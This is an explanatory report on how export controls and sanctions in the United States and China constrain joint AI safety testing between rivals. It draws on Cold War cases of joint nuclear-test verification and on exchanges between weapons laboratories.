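# Joint AI Safety Research Between Rival Countries Under Export Controls

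## What joint safety research would involve and which rules restrict it

In joint AI safety research, scientists from rival countries test AI systems together or check one another's claims about them. The rivals that matter most are the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Technical safety research uses computer science, engineering and mathematics to try to make AI systems less dangerous, for example by measuring whether a model can help someone write malicious software. Much of this research consists of running tests, and a rival will trust the results only if it can repeat the tests or watch them. But both governments restrict what may leave the country. Can scientists from rival countries test and verify AI systems together when chips, models and people cannot move freely?

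The answer depends heavily on what "together" means. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use *coordination* for parties that acknowledge shared views or pursue an agreed aim separately and in parallel, and *collaboration* for parties that do a piece of work jointly. They class the Seoul Ministerial Statement as coordination: ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to steer AI towards good uses, without any joint effort to act on it. A testing exercise that the American and British AI Safety Institutes ran together is their example of collaboration. (An AI institute, in this sense, is a government body that tests advanced models.)

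Whether two institutes run a safety test separately or jointly matters for export law because it affects what they exchange. If they agree on a test and each runs it at home, they need to exchange a document and, later, some results, while running it jointly may require them to exchange code, access to a model, and staff.

### Forms of joint work

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is *open-weight*, and anyone with enough hardware can test it. Otherwise, outsiders can only send it questions through the developer's service and read the answers.

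| Form of work | Kind | What has to cross a border |
|---|---|---|
| Co-written paper | Collaboration | Text, usually data and code |
| Shared test set | Either | Questions, answers and scoring code |
| Parallel tests of one model | Coordination | A test protocol and results; also weights, unless both sides already have them |
| Joint test | Collaboration | Code, raw results, and weights or remote access to the model |
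| Visit to a laboratory | Collaboration | People, and whatever they see and hear |
| Inspection of a computation | Collaboration | Training records, some or all of the weights and data, and access to suitable chips |

American and Chinese researchers co-author more papers than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and in AI safety China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner. Most American safety papers still have no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated much less than their researchers have.

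Inspecting a computation is the most demanding form of joint safety research. One party, the *prover*, declares how it trained or ran a model. The other, the *verifier*, reruns all or part of that computation to check whether it gives the declared result. The verifier needs chips for the rerun, as well as the materials that a company or government would least like to hand over.

### When an American export needs a licence

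The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), are the main American rules on exports of goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. A scientist who wants to send something to a Chinese colleague first has to determine whether the regulations cover it. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the text of August 2026, begins by including everything in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it is, and some foreign products made with American components or technology. It then lists exclusions.

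If the regulations cover the item, the scientist looks it up on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of controlled goods, software and technology. Covered items that are not on the list fall into a residual class called EAR99. Whether the item needs a licence depends on this classification and on its destination, recipient and use. A listed item may need a licence for China but not for Britain. An EAR99 item can usually go to either country without one, unless BIS restricts the particular recipient or purpose. An item can therefore be "subject to the EAR" and need no licence, as the regulations state, though people often assume otherwise.

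Under US law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, called a *deemed export*. "Technology" means technical information about developing, producing or using an item. A conversation counts as a release if it reveals controlled technology, and so does letting a visitor look at equipment. Object code, the machine-readable form of a program, is exempt from the deemed-export rule, but sending it abroad is still an ordinary export.

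A deemed export needs a licence only if sending the same thing to the person's home country would need one, according to *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The home country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. In a BIS example, an Indian who takes British citizenship counts as British, even if she keeps her Indian passport. The deemed export rule does not cover lawful permanent residents of the United States (green card holders), according to older BIS guidance. The rule may therefore cover one Chinese-born member of a research group but not another.

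### The exclusions for publication and research

Academic science stays outside this system mainly because of two exclusions. The first covers unclassified technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Posting them on an open website is enough, though encryption software has stricter rules. The exclusion also lets a researcher send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers before publication, if the intention is to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it. According to a Commerce Department brochure hosted by Cal State East Bay, an author may send a paper to a publisher abroad without a licence even if exports in the paper's field need one for every country except Canada.

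The second is the *fundamental research exclusion*. It covers technology and software that arise during, or result from, research in science, engineering or mathematics, provided that such results are ordinarily published and shared broadly and that the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. A company that supplies confidential information may review a paper before publication, but only to check that the paper doesn't reveal that information. If the company can veto publication of the findings, the exclusion no longer applies. This matters to outside testers, who often work under contract with the model's developer.

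The exclusion has two limits that safety researchers are likely to encounter. It covers the results of research but not controlled technology that someone brings in to carry it out. It also ends when the researchers decide to keep a result restricted, because the result then becomes subject to the regulations. Berkeley Lab's *Do I need a license to allow foreign national access* gives staff the same warning about conference talks, where publishable results need no licence but another party's proprietary data take the talk outside the exclusion.

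The second limit is a problem for testing because evaluators have good reason to withhold some material, and withholding it brings it back under the regulations. A test set loses much of its value once developers can train on the answers, and tests for dangerous knowledge, such as of pathogens or software vulnerabilities, may be unsafe to publish at all. Most scoring code and most lists of questions will probably be EAR99 and need no licence for an ordinary Chinese university. But somebody still has to classify the material and check the recipient, and a cautious university may prefer to say no.

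Two further provisions leave some room. The first exempts technology and software released for work on a technical standard if the participants intend to publish the standard and the material is EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons (with some additions for encryption and space items). The regulations count procedures for assessing conformity as standards work, so an agreed protocol for testing models could plausibly qualify. Under the second provision, storing unclassified files on a foreign server does not count as an export if they are encrypted end to end to a set standard and nobody deliberately stores them in a country under an American arms embargo (BIS's country group D:5, which includes China). Knowingly handing over the password, where that would release controlled material, needs the same authorisation as handing over the material itself, so this provision does not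 permit giving a Chinese partner access to controlled files.

### The Entity List and the SDN list

Controls also apply to particular organisations. The Commerce Department's Entity List lists foreign organisations, including universities, that cannot receive specified items without a licence. Often the restriction covers everything subject to the EAR, so an EAR99 test script that can be sent to one Chinese university without a licence may need one for another. The listing does not forbid contact, and a published paper is outside the EAR even when the reader works at a listed university.

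The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN list) is much harsher. It imposes *blocking sanctions*, under which Americans may have almost no dealings with the listed person or organisation. These sanctions depend on who the other party is, rather than what the scientist is sending. The EAR's exclusions for publication and research do not settle whether a collaboration is allowed, because they limit only the Commerce Department's rules.

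The lists also treat subsidiaries differently. Blocking sanctions automatically cover any entity that listed persons own 50 percent or more (JD Supra, *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the same test for the Entity List on 29 September 2025. Until then, the list had covered only the organisations it named (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). After trade talks with China, BIS suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) records a later notice that extends the suspension. During the suspension, an unlisted research institute that is half owned by a listed company needs no licence on that ground.

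Universities leave much of this checking to their staff. According to Bucknall and colleagues, national guidance may ask academics to check a partner's name against the sanctions lists, consult the Commerce Control List and consider any military links, but few of these tools address the particular features of a given technology. Other agencies handle visas.

### Chips and weights at the end of 2026

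The tightest controls are on hardware. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the rules before November 2026 required a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to send them anywhere if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, another D:5 country or Macau. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy slightly. The Bureau now reviews applications to sell Nvidia H200-class chips to China case by case and with conditions, instead of presuming it will refuse them.

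Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent access to them over the internet, for example in a Malaysian data centre. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. On 16 November 2026 it released an interim rule that largely closes this route. Under the rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. That equals roughly 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers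 above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States.

Testing a finished model generally takes far fewer than 750 such chips, so most evaluations would fall below the threshold, but repeating a large training run in full would exceed it. Under the interpretation in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS adds up the access that all the companies in scope receive at one data centre or at several linked ones, so even a small testing project's host might need a licence because of its other customers. The only notable exemption is for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. The law firm also doubts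 whether BIS has the statutory authority for every part of the rule, since the bureau had earlier backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, and Congress never passed it.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the announcement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Beijing had threatened countermeasures on 17 November, but that its account of the meeting did not mention the chip restrictions and called for closer coordination on AI safety risks. Neither government seems to think that restricting chips rules out talking about safety.

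The formal rules on model weights have moved in the other direction. In January 2025 BIS created a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the control required a licence for every destination but did not cover published weights or closed models less powerful than the best published one. BIS believed at the time that no existing model met the definition. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the framework containing the control, and the rule of November 2026 rescinded it.

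At the end of 2026, the Commerce Control List has no entry specifically for model weights. Published weights, like other public information, are outside the EAR. Unpublished weights in the United States presumably remain subject to it as EAR99 unless another entry fits, so exporters would need to check the recipient and the intended use. Even without a standing rule, BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that in June 2026 BIS sent the American developer Anthropic an unpublished letter barring foreigners from accessing two new models without a licence.

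### China's export rules

Chinese law can also stop the same exchange. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers goods, technologies and services with military uses. It applies to transfers out of China and to Chinese citizens or organisations that supply a controlled item to a foreigner, which is close to a deemed-export rule. A separate catalogue lists technologies whose export is prohibited or requires a licence, and in 2020 the Ministry of Commerce added some AI techniques to it, including algorithms for personalised recommendations. Under the Data Security Law of 2021 and its implementing rules, an organisation must pass a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad, and the Personal Information Protection Law adds conditions for personal data. Rules issued in March 2024 waive these procedures for data from academic cooperation that contain no important or personal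 data. Test questions and scores would normally qualify for the waiver, but records of real users' conversations with a model would not. China also controls mineral exports and has used those controls in trade negotiations. In the settlement of late 2025, it agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, as National Law Review (2025) reported. Despite all these rules, Chinese companies have continued to publish the weights of their leading models, which gives American testers more access to Chinese systems than Chinese testers have to the closed American ones.

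### A worked example

A Chinese citizen studying for a doctorate in California on a student visa, with no green card, may read a safety paper on a public website and send it to a friend in Beijing. No export rule applies, whatever the paper is about and wherever she reads it, because published information is outside the EAR.

Her supervisor then gives her the unpublished code behind the paper's evaluation. If the group produced the code in open research and means to publish it, the fundamental research exclusion applies and she needs no licence. If the group has instead agreed with a company to keep the code confidential, the code is subject to the EAR, and giving her the source code is a deemed export to China. That needs a licence only if sending the code to China would. An ordinary scoring script most likely doesn't need one, but code that contains something on the control list, such as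 certain encryption software, may. If she emails the confidential script to a colleague at a university on the Entity List, that is an actual export to a listed recipient, and it probably needs a licence even though the script is EAR99.

Later she joins a project on chips that could report what computations they have run, and a partner company offers to show her how it manufactures gate-all-around transistors, a structure used in the most advanced chips. The fundamental research exclusion does not cover the company's process, even if the project will publish everything it finds, because the company is bringing that technology into the research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Regional stability*, in its February 2025 text, requires a licence to release this technology to a Chinese national, and showing it to her on a screen is a release. The same text exempts deemed exports from the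 licence requirements for advanced AI chips, so those provisions, at least, would let the company explain the design of a controlled AI chip to her in California without a licence. It would need a licence to send the same explanation to China. She could also learn about very high-speed circuits in a course from the university's catalogue, because the regulations exclude what such courses teach.

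## American and Soviet scientists measure nuclear tests and a warhead together, 1986–1989

Between 1986 and 1989, American and Soviet scientists ran three experiments to find out how well each country could check the other's claims about its nuclear weapons. They set up seismometers around a Soviet test site, measured one nuclear explosion in each country, and took radiation readings of a warhead on a Soviet cruiser. A private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), organised the first and third experiments with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and the two governments ran the second. The first experiment needed an American export licence and American visas, and the visas caused far more trouble.

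The first two experiments grew out of a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed in 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to a *yield*, or energy release, of 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not ratify the treaty, but both governments said they were complying with it from 1976. Throughout the 1980s, American administrations still accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) attributes the accusation to a mistake in converting seismic readings into yields. Paine was not neutral, because he worked for NRDC, which wanted a complete test ban. But *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987), by a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey and a defence analyst at Argonne National Laboratory,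 had already reached the same conclusion.

### How Nevada's rock made Soviet tests look too large

A seismologist on another continent cannot measure the yield of an explosion directly. She measures the ground motion it causes, mainly from P waves (the compression waves that arrive first), and averages readings from many stations into a magnitude, *m*. She then uses a formula that relates magnitude to the yield *Y* in kilotons:

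*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

The logarithm is to base 10, and the constants *a* and *b* come from past explosions of known yield. The Americans had taken theirs from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. In hard rock, *b* is much the same everywhere, but *a* depends on what lies beneath the site. The hot upper mantle under Nevada absorbs much of the P wave, while the rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs less. An explosion at the Soviet site therefore registers a higher magnitude than an equal one in Nevada, a difference seismologists call the *bias*.

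The Americans had seen the effect on their own territory. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons.

For large explosions in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh give log *Y* = 1.25*m* − 4.95, or *m* = 3.96 + 0.8 log *Y*. They put the bias at Semipalatinsk at 0.45. An explosion of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal maximum, would register 3.96 + 0.8 × 2.18, or about 5.70, if set off in Nevada. The same explosion at Semipalatinsk would register 6.15. An analyst who put 6.15 into the Nevada formula would get log *Y* = 2.74, or about 550 kilotons, and wrongly conclude that the Soviet Union had far exceeded the limit.

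The American government accepted in 1977 that it needed a correction, but the one it chose was only 0.2. The table shows what difference that makes with the same constants. (The government's own constants were classified, so the figures illustrate its error and do not reproduce its calculations.)

| Correction subtracted from the Soviet magnitude | Yield inferred for a true 150-kiloton test | True yield above which a test seems to break the limit |
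|---|---|---|
| None | about 550 kilotons | about 41 kilotons |
| 0.2, as the US government chose | about 310 kilotons | about 73 kilotons |
| 0.45, as Evernden and Marsh estimated | 150 kilotons | 150 kilotons |

With the official correction, a Soviet test at half the permitted yield could look like a violation. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Air Force's scientific review panel had recommended the low figure because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating the yield of a Soviet test. This created a high risk of false accusations.

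Seismic estimates also had a random error, which officials described as a "factor of two", meaning that about 95 out of 100 readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining independent kinds of seismic wave reduces this error to a factor of about 1.6 with two kinds and 1.5 with three, but it does not correct a wrong value of *a*. The direct way to correct *a* is to record an explosion of known yield at the same site, and the treaty's original protocol provided for the two countries to exchange such data after ratification. Some senators would not ratify the treaty because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests. Without ratification, the data that might have reassured them did not arrive until June 1988.

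Evernden and Marsh had worked out the bias without access to the Soviet site. Rayleigh waves, which travel along the earth's surface, are hardly affected by the hot mantle under Nevada, and the yields they gave for Soviet tests were a quarter to a third of those from uncorrected P waves. Arrival times that Soviet stations had published for decades also pointed to a bias of about 0.45. Even with this correction, the five largest recent Soviet explosions averaged 175 kilotons. The Soviet Union might have gone slightly over the 150-kiloton limit, or the bias might have been slightly larger. Measurements from abroad could show that the worst accusations were probably wrong, but they couldn't settle whether the largest tests had exceeded the limit.

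### Private seismometers in Kazakhstan

In the summer of 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests and said verification would not be an obstacle to a permanent ban. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, saw this as an opportunity. At a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986, he proposed that American and Soviet scientists jointly staff seismic stations next to each country's main test site, without waiting for a treaty. Evgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy, obtained his government's approval, and on 28 May the two organisations signed an agreement for three stations in each country. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, recalls that NRDC then raised about $1 million in three weeks, and that seismologists from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego agreed to go at very short notice.

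The project was private only on the American side. *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), issued by the Communist Party's Central Committee on 9 July, put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet team and told the party's propaganda department to promote the project with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the monitoring stations. The Americans knew they might be useful to Moscow. One scientist recruited for the work told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, that he strongly suspected the Soviets had more than scientific reasons but thought the experiments would be valuable anyway.

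NRDC needed an American licence to export the seismometers and recorders. In 1986 the Commerce Department granted one in little more than a week, although NRDC was a private group whose aims the administration disliked. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) mentions "quiet encouragement and assistance" from within the executive branch. The government had earlier withheld the same kind of equipment from its own negotiators' project. In 1979, during official talks on a complete test ban, the American delegation proposed an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk. The Soviets accepted a few months later, but by then the United States had tightened its technology controls in response to the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and it decided that it could not supply the equipment.

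The joint team opened its first station at Karkaralinsk on 9 July 1986 and had two more, at Bayanaul and Karasu, by the end of August. All three were within about 200 kilometres of the test site. The first instruments were portable surface seismometers, mostly on loan from Scripps. Soviet crews meanwhile drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where there is less surface noise, and in early 1987 the Americans began installing high-frequency seismometers in them. The scientists published the makers and models of the instruments in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987), a paper with American and Soviet authors that also describes a planned computer link between California and Moscow.

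The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987 and ordered the stations shut down around each test. A military official flew to each station a few days beforehand and sealed the instruments, and an official returned the day after the test so that the team could switch them back on. Getting the scientists back to the remote sites took so long that the stations were off for about half the time in the first weeks. The original agreement had left open whether the stations could record tests, and the two sides had later agreed in a memorandum that the research did not require it. Soviet officials maintained that the purpose was to verify that nobody was testing, which did not require measuring tests.

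This was a serious restriction, since nearby recordings of Soviet tests were the most obvious data for American seismologists to want. But the orders to switch off the stations gave NRDC official advance notice of Soviet tests, which no outsider had received before. The stations could also still record American tests. P waves lose the same amount of energy between Nevada and Kazakhstan in either direction, and the US government knew the yields of its own tests, so the strength of those tests' signals in Kazakhstan helped determine the bias. Cochran reported in April 1987 that the preliminary analysis was consistent with Soviet compliance.

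In September 1987 the team also set off three chemical explosions near the test site, two of 10 tons and one of 20. They were meant to resemble a one-kiloton nuclear test in a large underground cavern, which a cheating government might use to muffle the signal. The stations picked up strong signals, including the high frequencies that help to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987) reported that an earthquake near New Zealand happened to begin registering just before one of the explosions, and that the two were easy to tell apart. Charles Archambeau, who led the seismic research, concluded that a muffled one-kiloton test at or near the site would be detectable across more than 3 million square kilometres. He was extrapolating from three explosions and had a stake in the project, but nobody could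 have made the measurements from outside the country.

A second agreement, signed in June 1987, let the Americans measure Soviet tests, but only from farther away. It provided for five stations more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site, which could keep recording during tests. The Academy would staff them, and both sides would receive all the data.

### Visas for the Soviet seismologists

The American half of the project was much less successful. In September 1986 NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to help choose station sites around the Nevada Test Site. The Reagan administration delayed their visas until after the planned departure date. It then said they could visit the proposed sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the administration's preferred measuring technique, at the test site. Otherwise they could stay for seven days but had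 to keep away from the proposed sites.

President Reagan had invited Soviet experts to such a demonstration in April, but Moscow had not taken up the offer. Soviet officials now replied that academic seismologists were the wrong delegation for it. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), another American reason for keeping the visitors away from the stations was that they did not represent the Soviet government. The seismologists came for the week anyway and chose three sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps in a room in California.

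In February 1987 NRDC invited three seismologists to work in the United States for two months, and the administration set the same conditions. Velikhov tried to break the deadlock by holding a workshop in Moscow, where Soviet experts presented papers on CORRTEX. He invited specialists from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, but they did not attend. Physics Today reported that the seismologists still had no visas in November. The Black Rock Desert wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment* records a 10-ton chemical explosion in Nevada in April 1988. Newspaper headlines at the time described it as an American–Soviet test, so the administration may have relented by then.

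The restriction seems unlikely to have protected any secret, since the proposed sites were in the open country of Nevada and eastern California and the administration was willing to show the visitors a nuclear test. Cochran said the administration was using the seismologists to promote CORRTEX. He was an interested party, but the conditions support his explanation.

### The governments' experiment of 1988

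CORRTEX measures an explosion from close by. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes and shortens the cable. Instruments record how fast the cable shortens over a few milliseconds, and analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

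CORRTEX infers the yield from movement in the ground, as seismology does, although the administration called it a direct measurement. For a test of about 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between device and cable changes the result by about 50 kilotons. The Soviets argued that CORRTEX was good for measuring one's own tests but poor for measuring a rival's, because the visitor has to rely on the host for information about the device's position and the rock.

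They still accepted it, at least for an experiment. In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats with the treaty's verification rules, and the laboratories went on to hold much longer exchanges after the Cold War. At the Washington summit in December 1987, the two countries agreed to hold a Joint Verification Experiment, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). Each country would explode one device at its own site, and scientists from both countries would measure both explosions.

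The Air Force flew the American equipment to Semipalatinsk. Photograph captions in *JVE at Nevada Test Site*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, mention 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX gear, including an 11-ton container of recording instruments. The Los Angeles Times article *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported that the United States had 34 technicians at the Soviet site in the summer of 1988, and that six of the Soviet scientists in Nevada had already been there during three American tests. Eighteen months earlier, the administration had refused to let three seismologists visit a few seismometers outside the test site.

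The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. Van der Vink and Paine, citing press reports, put the CORRTEX readings at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. TASS, the Soviet news agency, announced that the American technique had shown the United States exceeding the limit, while distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, which was within it. If the true figure was 140, CORRTEX read 11 to 16 per cent too high, well within the 30 per cent error that the administration claimed for it. American officials said the explosion had complied with the treaty. They were probably right, but they had spent years treating similar overshoots in Soviet tests as evidence of cheating.

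The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used surface and body waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurement. They relied on calibration curves from before the experiment, so the comparison was a real test of the seismic method, though it covered only one explosion.

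At Semipalatinsk, the visitors mainly gained an independent yield for a Soviet test, which seismologists could compare with its magnitude to check the constant *a*. Once they have that constant for a site, they can measure later tests there from a distance. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded before the experiment, in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), that CORRTEX would not do significantly better than well-calibrated seismology. Van der Vink and Paine cite this conclusion to support their argument, but it is not independent support, because van der Vink had directed the study. CORRTEX also cannot be used on a secret test, because someone has to drill the hole beforehand. Re-running a declared AI computation has the same weakness, since it reveals nothing about an undeclared one.

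Scientists outside government could not use all of the new data, because the American government declined to publish the yields the Soviet Union had given it for its joint test and five earlier ones. Cochran testified in a lawsuit over the data that Soviet officials had no objection to publication, while the former American ambassador to the talks said the two sides had never agreed on it. In 1989 a Soviet journal printed the yields of many past tests. Independent seismologists had recordings from Norway for four of these, and all four seismic readings fell within the error range claimed for CORRTEX.

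### Did the private project lead to the official one?

The governments negotiated new verification protocols that drew on the joint experiment. The Senate then consented unanimously to ratification on 25 September 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. In *Советско-американский проект* ("Soviet–American Project"), Amramina and Pilipenko see the NRDC agreement as evidence that non-governmental organisations can achieve what politicians cannot.

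In April 1986, a month before NRDC signed its agreement, Reagan invited Soviet experts to see CORRTEX in Nevada. The 1988 experiment was much closer to his proposal than to Cochran's. The White House called the experiment "the result of a U.S. initiative" in a statement in the Reagan Library (1988). Although administrations tend to claim credit for agreements, Reagan's earlier invitation supports this claim, and NRDC itself mentions the invitation in its report of November 1986.

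A weaker version of this claim is more plausible. NRDC says that moderate members of Congress saw its project as a sign of a new Soviet attitude to verification, and that this led the House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The provision was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. After the two governments announced new testing talks in September 1987, Physics Today suggested only that the project "may have helped".

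Van der Vink and Paine offer a different explanation for the official experiment. They argue that the administration promoted CORRTEX to delay a complete test ban, by spending time on a technique for measuring large, announced explosions instead of on detecting small, secret ones. They quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who described this reasoning among his colleagues in 1988. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that Moscow had gone along because it did not want to offend Washington while it sought agreements on strategic and conventional weapons. On this account, NRDC's project influenced the official experiment by adding to the pressure for a test ban that the administration wanted to deflect, which was hardly the influence NRDC had hoped for.

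The project's effect on seismology is much easier to trace. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey continue NRDC's work with 12 stations in the Soviet Union, and the White House rejected the idea. But American universities had noticed that the Soviets would now accept foreign instruments, and in April 1988 their seismological consortium, IRIS, set up a joint programme with the Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy. By 1993 the programme ran 11 stations in the former Soviet Union, including one in Obninsk, and a comparable number in the United States were sending data to Russia.

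The effect of better measurement on ratification is also uncertain. In February 1990 the Bush administration softened the charge of "likely" violations, saying only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit, and the new protocols addressed senators' doubts. Van der Vink and Paine think the long delay had more to do with disagreement in Washington over whether to limit testing at all. The Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits, and a treaty that still allowed 150-kiloton tests did not threaten their weapons programme. The joint experiment removed a technical objection at a time when both governments wanted an agreement.

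### Radiation readings on the *Slava*

By 1989 arms control negotiators also needed a way to verify whether a cruise missile on a ship carried a nuclear warhead. Cochran and Velikhov, who had led the seismic project, arranged another demonstration. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy let five American physicists bring a gamma-ray detector aboard the cruiser *Slava*, at anchor in the Black Sea off Yalta. Neither government had knowingly let outsiders bring such an instrument so close to one of its warheads before.

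Uranium and plutonium isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a high-resolution germanium detector can identify them. The physicists placed one on the missile's launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead, and recorded for 20 minutes. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports clear signs of uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential materials of a nuclear weapon. It estimates that the same equipment would probably have identified both from 4 metres away. Soviet scientists made their own measurements, and *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes how a neutron detector on a helicopter also found the warhead.

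The host would worry that such readings reveal how the weapon works. Fetter and colleagues concluded that theirs did not reveal detailed information about the design. If that is right, an inspector can confirm that a warhead is present without learning much more about it, which is roughly what a government would want before letting a rival near its weapons. They judged only what their own detector could reveal, and a longer or more sensitive measurement might reveal more.

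American officials were not persuaded that such inspections would be useful. They told the NRDC group that visits to American warships would conflict with the Navy's policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons, and might expose details of warhead design. They also pointed out that a navy could shield its warheads, hide them below deck or leave them on shore until it needed them. The *Slava* readings did not show that inspectors could overcome such evasion, because the launcher stood unshielded above the deck and the Soviets had told the physicists where to look.

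## Exchanges between American, Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories

In the 1990s the three American nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) began joint work with their counterparts in Russia and then in China. Participants called the method *lab-to-lab* cooperation. Scientists visited each other, agreed on tasks among themselves and carried them out together, with little involvement from diplomats. The Russian programme lasted about two decades, but the Chinese one collapsed after about four years amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

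Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, led much of the work with Russia and China. In an interview with Los Alamos National Laboratory, he recalls a Soviet scientist telling him at dinner after the joint nuclear test of 1988 that the two sides should be doing joint science experiments instead of joint verification experiments. Much of the first-hand history of both programmes comes from Hecker, who defends them.

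### The Russian laboratories, 1992–2014

The Soviet side made the first offer in 1990, when Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, invited American weapons scientists to the secret cities that housed the Soviet weapons laboratories. According to Physics Today's review of *Doomed to Cooperate*, a book Hecker edited, the hosts had proposals for joint research ready when the Americans arrived, and later wrote to suggest exchange visits between the laboratories. Hecker struggled to get permission from Washington. The scientists had known for about a year what they wanted to do together when he finally persuaded the energy secretary, James Watkins, in early December 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union collapsed.

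In February 1992 the directors of the two main Russian weapons laboratories, at Sarov and Snezhinsk, became the first Russian weapons directors to visit Livermore and Los Alamos. Two weeks later Hecker and John Nuckolls, the director of Livermore, flew to Sarov, then called Arzamas-16, where the Soviet Union had built its first atomic bomb (*Side-by-Side as Equals*, Los Alamos Science, 1996). Yuli Khariton, the scientific leader of the Soviet nuclear programme, waited in a cold wind to meet their plane (Hecker, 2017).

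The US government now had its own reason to agree, because the Soviet collapse had left large stocks of warheads, plutonium and enriched uranium in a country in turmoil. It set up the Nunn–Lugar programme to help keep them safe. The American laboratories worked directly with the Russian institutes on *material protection, control and accounting*: barriers and sensors to keep intruders out, rules about who may handle the material, and measurements and records that show whether any is missing. The scientists also did basic research, for example on fusion experiments driven by electrical pulses generated with explosives. The Belfer Center lists advancing nuclear science among the programme's aims, along with security and non-proliferation.

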